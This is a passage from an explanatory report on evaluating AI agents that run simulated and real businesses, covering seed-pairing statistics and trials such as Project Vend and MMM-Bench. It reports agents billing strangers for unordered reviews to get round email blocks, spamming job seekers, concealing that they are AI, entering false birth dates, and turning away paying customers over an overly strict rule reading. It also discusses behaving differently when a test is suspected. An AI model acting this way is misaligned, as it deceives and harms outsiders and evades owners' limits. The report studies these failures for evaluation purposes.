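Sol's two bankruptcies in three runs give no more precise an estimate, since they are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Even the difference between Sol and Qwen could be chance. If the two models were equally reliable and had two bankruptcies between them in three runs each, both would be Sol's one time in five.

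Detecting a difference in average performance also takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* calculates that, on its task, an evaluator would need about 21 runs of each model to detect an upgrade from one to the other, and between 39 and 113 runs of each agent to tell the agents apart.

### Comparing agents on the same seeds

Evaluators can learn more from each run by giving every agent the same seeds. In this invented example, two agents each manage a shop under the same five seeds, with profits shown in thousands of dollars.

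| Seed | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 9 | 7 | 2 |

An evaluator who treated these as ten unrelated runs would estimate A's advantage as 2 with a standard error of 2.8, which is too uncertain to show that A is better. Most of that uncertainty comes from some seeds being easier than others. Taking the difference within each seed removes this variation and lowers the standard error to 0.3.

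The general formula is

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

The covariance is positive if both agents tend to do well on the same seeds. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) confirms in an economic simulation that pairing reduces variance in that case and gives no benefit if the results are unrelated. Pairing can even increase variance if conditions that favour one agent hurt the other. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which traces the technique to 1953, gives an example in which pairing does not reduce variance.

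Pairing works best when the simulator has separate random streams. Zang's FromPitch2Board, for example, has separate streams for days, matches and scouting. Across 32 pairs of runs, GPT-5.6's results dropped by an average of 11.3 points a season when it took on selling and budgets, with a standard error of only 2.3.

Running a scripted manager on the same seeds as the models can show whether those seeds were unusually hard. Zang first ran the script on 100 seeds and set its average score to zero. On the eight seeds used to test the models, the script scored −0.09. GPT-5.6 scored 0.08 as a manager on those seeds, 0.17 better than the script.

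Pairing leaves the language model's own randomness in place, as *ERRAND* (2026) notes, so two agents whose decisions vary widely still need many seeds.

### Three runs in one world

All of CEO-Bench's runs used seed 42. The three attempts show how much a model's behaviour varies in one market, but not how the model would do if the recession came earlier or a competitor launched a better product in a different month. With *S* seeds and *R* runs on each,

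variance of the average = *W*/*S* + *M*/(*S* × *R*),

where *W* is the variance between worlds and *M* is the variance between runs in the same world. Extra runs on one seed reduce only the second term.

Suppose both sources of variation have a standard deviation of $3 million, so *W* and *M* are both 9. Three runs on one seed give a variance of 9 + 3 = 12, or an uncertainty of about $3.5 million. One run on each of three seeds gives 3 + 3 = 6, or about $2.4 million. An evaluator who uses only one seed is also likely to be overconfident, because the three results differ only because of the model. The uncertainty estimated from them would be about $1.7 million, half the true figure.

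FM-Bench runs each model once on each of three seeds. This covers more worlds than repeating runs on the same seed, but it can't show why a model's results vary. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores had a standard deviation of 22.7 points, compared with 0.15 for Kimi K2.6. Haiku's results may vary from run to run in any world, or it may do badly in one particular world. Two runs on each seed would begin to separate these explanations.

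### What the runs cost

The best CEO-Bench runs cost $153 in model fees for GPT-5.6 Sol, $265 for Fable 5 and $348 for Opus 4.8. Gemini 3 Flash's best run cost only $1.19, partly because its company was bankrupt by day 150. FM-Bench runs cost between $18 and $191. At $265 per CEO-Bench run, the 29 runs without a failure needed to show that Fable 5 fails less than 10% of the time would cost about $7,700, and the 299 needed for 1% would cost about $79,000.

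The reference rules are scripts, so running them costs almost nothing. FM-Bench can simulate 20 years in 76 seconds on one processor core, so evaluators can run the rules on hundreds of seeds to learn how much the worlds differ before they pay for any model runs. They can then spend their budget on the comparisons that matter. If two agents are so close that telling them apart would take a hundred runs each, a buyer who picks the wrong one loses little on average. A difference between a 1% and a 10% chance of bankruptcy matters much more, and three runs will usually miss it.

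## From simulation to real operations

More simulated runs make a score more precise, but they can't show whether the agent would do as well in a real business. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving agents real money, customers and staff. Most of these agents lost money, and some caused trouble for strangers.

High benchmark scores don't guarantee useful work in other jobs either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

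### Where a simulated score can mislead

Simulated customers may be too easy to find. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs calculates sales from factors such as price, weather and season, so customers buy as long as the agent stocks and prices the machine sensibly. GPT-6 Astra could lead that leaderboard without having to make anyone aware of its machine. A new business has to get people's attention before it can sell anything, and in several of the real trials hardly anyone noticed the agent's business.

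A simulator also leaves out most of the consequences of a decision. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) describes an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a real café with no stove. When the staff objected, the agent suggested using the high-speed oven, but they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. A simulator would count the eggs as ordinary stock unless it had a rule about stoves.

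Simulated business partners can be too easy to exploit, like the suppliers that reward promises the agent never keeps. In the real trials, people more often exploited the agent. A model may also behave differently when it identifies a situation as a likely test.

### Claude's office shop

The first well-documented trial was only partly real. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a payment tablet, and its customers were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler. The agent's emails could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

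The agent found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

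In the second phase, reported in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic switched to newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks one of the most useful changes, but the trial can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made several at once. The employees who were the agent's customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts.

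Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. An evaluator who counted only discounts would have thought that the second agent had solved the problem.

Both agents were also ready to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The company then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try to break the system. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A good record with friendly customers is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle hostile ones.

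Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it became boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Anthropic was more cautious in its December 2025 report, writing that the agents still needed a great deal of human support.

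### A shop and a café open to the public

Dealing with the public proved harder. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Andon Labs opened a shop there in April 2026 and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. According to Slashdot, the news site SFGate visited in September and found that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

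The Stockholm café opened the same month, with an agent called Mona managing a budget of about $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported on 12 May that the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, and that the agent was driving it out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS (2026) published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Either view was possible so early on, because the café had real sales and some of the spending was for setup.

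As of November, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*).

Both agents had trouble with memory. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a few employees, and an Andon employee told the Associated Press that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its context. Luna wrote a policy on lateness and then forgot it, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. The worker it eventually dismissed had by then been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The leading models in Vending-Bench 2 show no such decline, but they have purpose-built reminders and no staff to manage.

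Andon Labs also runs radio stations with AI agents. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) summarises what Andon Labs has seen across its real operations, including lying, collusion and poor long-term planning. Some of the misconduct seen in simulated businesses has therefore also appeared in real ones.

### Invoices for work nobody ordered

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents with real money, put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of an iPhone app for 24 hours. It gave the agent $350 and told it to grow the business as much as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue.

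To raise the number of users, the agent spent $99.50 on a campaign for 50 paid testers and encouraged them to buy the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and made the app free just before the deadline. This is an end-of-run effect in a real business, because giving the app away could raise the user count before measurement ended but left the owner with nothing to charge for.

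Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as they could. Its write-up, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), reports no revenue apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents sent 2,797 emails in total.

Qwen 3.8 sold reviews of public software projects. It sent some project owners a free review. When its email services began blocking it, it used the payment company Stripe, which delivers invoices by email, to bill strangers for further reviews they had never ordered. It sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350. The agent considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate way to sell. Grok 4.5 collected hundreds of job seekers' addresses from a public forum and advertised a CV-writing service to them. One recipient complained of getting about three emails a day. Grok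 also sent invoices when it reached its email limit, but billed only $81.

Other agents did very little, and Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 hours without a break. Each model was run only once, so the trial shows that such behaviour can happen, but not how often. It also provides little evidence about whether people wanted the products, because the seven businesses had only 11 genuine visitors between them. Even a shop that sells to 4% of its visitors would have a 64% chance of making no sales to 11 people.

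### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs set stricter rules for its *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), published in December 2026. Three models each started five businesses of their own choosing, with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website, email and a way to take payments. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

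All 15 businesses lost money. The table ranks the models by average profit. Average spending is the average loss plus the average revenue.

| Model | Sales | Total revenue | Average spending per business | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $342 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $282 | $256 | $130, $311 |

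Astra came first by doing the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. According to Andon Labs, Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. A Chinese news report on the test, *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (新智元, 2026), adds Andon's comment that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

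In MMM-Bench, an agent that never opened a business would have kept its $1,000 and beaten all three models. In FM-Bench, by contrast, every model beat the idle player.

Declining a bad investment is a business skill, so the ranking is a reasonable measure of which model lost the least in 77 hours. It is a much weaker measure of which model could build a business. A new firm normally spends money before it earns any, and the score doesn't count a working website, a satisfied customer or knowledge of which advertisements attract buyers. The short horizon therefore favours caution, even when the model's reasons for it are poor.

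Claude's businesses earned about 41 cents for each dollar they spent. All 12 sales in the test came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, close to the $1,710 Claude spent in total. That estimate assumes the extra orders would have been the same size and cost nothing to deliver, but it suggests Claude was much closer to running a working business than Astra, which ranked above it.

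Even the order of the first two models is uncertain. The gap between their average losses is $113, with a standard error of about $88. Half of Claude's total loss came from one business, which sold funeral programmes, and without it the gap would be $38.

The ranking also leaves out the cost of running the models. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, model fees came to around $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent on everything else. Such fees look trivial next to the millions a simulated company earns, but a real business has to pay them out of its revenue.

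Profit didn't reflect the agents' conduct either. Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to enter a false date.

### Protecting the people involved

An agent's mistakes in a real trial, unlike those in a simulation, can harm real people. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed and carried out the dismissal that Luna had recommended at the San Francisco shop. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave the agent no means to pay, so it had to ask a person before buying anything.

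These measures protect employees and owners better than they protect outsiders, such as job applicants who don't know they are part of an experiment and so can't consent to it. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that, by Andon's own account, Luna chose not to tell some applicants that it was an AI because it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them.

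Bottleneck Labs stopped the Qwen and Grok runs when it learned of the spam and invoices. It cancelled every invoice and disabled the agents' accounts. Qwen's run stopped only after recipients of its emails complained. The MMM-Bench ban on contacting strangers is a better protection because it applies before anyone is bothered, but it also prevents the test from showing what the same models would do without the ban.

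### Why real trials are hard to compare

Nobody can rerun the café's first summer with a different model. MMM-Bench partly gets around this by running all its businesses during the same 77 hours, so every agent faced the same holiday season, much as agents in a simulator share a seed. But each agent chose its own businesses, so the results can't be used to separate good ideas from good management. Giving every model the same five ideas would help separate the two. Giving some people the same money and rules would also provide a fairer comparison than the 4% figure, which comes from businesses that may have had much longer to improve their advertising.

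The inaction baseline is easy to work out for the owner, who would have kept the $1,000 if the business had never opened, but it is unknowable for everyone else. The people who bought funeral programmes might otherwise have gone to a local printer, and another tenant might have run a busier café in the same building.

Short trials mostly measure how well an agent starts a business, so they can miss slow damage. The lake manager, for example, was ahead for five months while emptying the lake. The problem with longer trials is that the agent rarely stays the same. Anthropic kept changing its shop's models and tools, and says there was no clear boundary between the two phases.

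An owner with many similar sites could run a fairer test. With 20 vending machines, the owner could assign ten at random to an agent and leave ten with the current manager, then swap them after six months. After the swap, the owner could see what condition each had left its machines in. The test would still take a year, and the agent might be out of date by the end.

### When the model suspects a test

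Language models sometimes say that they may be in a test. If they suspect the same in simulated businesses, their good conduct there may reflect what they do when they think someone is watching.

Claude Fable 5's remark about skipping refunds to simulated customers suggests that the error could also go the other way. An evaluator can't correct a score for test awareness without knowing which effect is larger.

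An evaluator could test this by copying a real shop's emails, orders and complaints into a simulator and comparing the agent's decisions in each. If it pays refunds to the real customers but not to the simulated ones, its record in simulation is a poor guide to its conduct in the real shop. But an agent running a real business may still have reason to suspect that it is in a simulation. The agent in Project Vend discovered that it was communicating through the messaging service Slack, though its instructions described the channel as email. Luna seems to have had fewer doubts. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, it writes that Andon Labs could have given it a simulation but instead gave it a real lease and real employees. What the agent wrote may differ from what influences its decisions.

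### Releasing an agent in stages

Because simulations miss so much and real mistakes affect other people, it makes sense to give an agent more freedom gradually. Simulation comes first because it can expose an agent that often goes bankrupt without anyone losing a business. The agent can then suggest decisions for a real shop while a human manager makes the final ones. This step catches mistakes such as ordering eggs for a shop with no stove, but it can't show long-run results because the human keeps the shop in order. Those results can be measured only when the agent runs the shop and has to deal with the effects of its earlier decisions, at first with little money, customers who know about the trial, and a person who approves each purchase.

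Evaluators should record every time a person steps in. If a shop makes a profit because employees stopped a dozen bad contracts, that profit isn't evidence that the agent could make one alone. If nobody counts these interventions, the owner may remove the supervision because the results look good, and the results may then get worse.

Limits need to cover what an agent does to people, whichever tool it uses. Qwen's email providers limited its messages, so it used invoices to reach people. A daily limit on how many strangers it could contact by any means would have covered both emails and invoices. Software can enforce such a limit and pause the agent until a person reviews what it was trying to do.

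Staged release delays whatever good the agent would do, and it can miss problems, because an agent may behave well under close supervision and badly once the limits are gone. That is one reason to keep monitoring after release. Another is that the business changes. According to Luna's post, novelty brings people in only once, customers learn which tricks work on an agent, and the model's supplier may replace it with a new version. A new version should go back to an earlier stage, because the old version's record doesn't describe the new agent.
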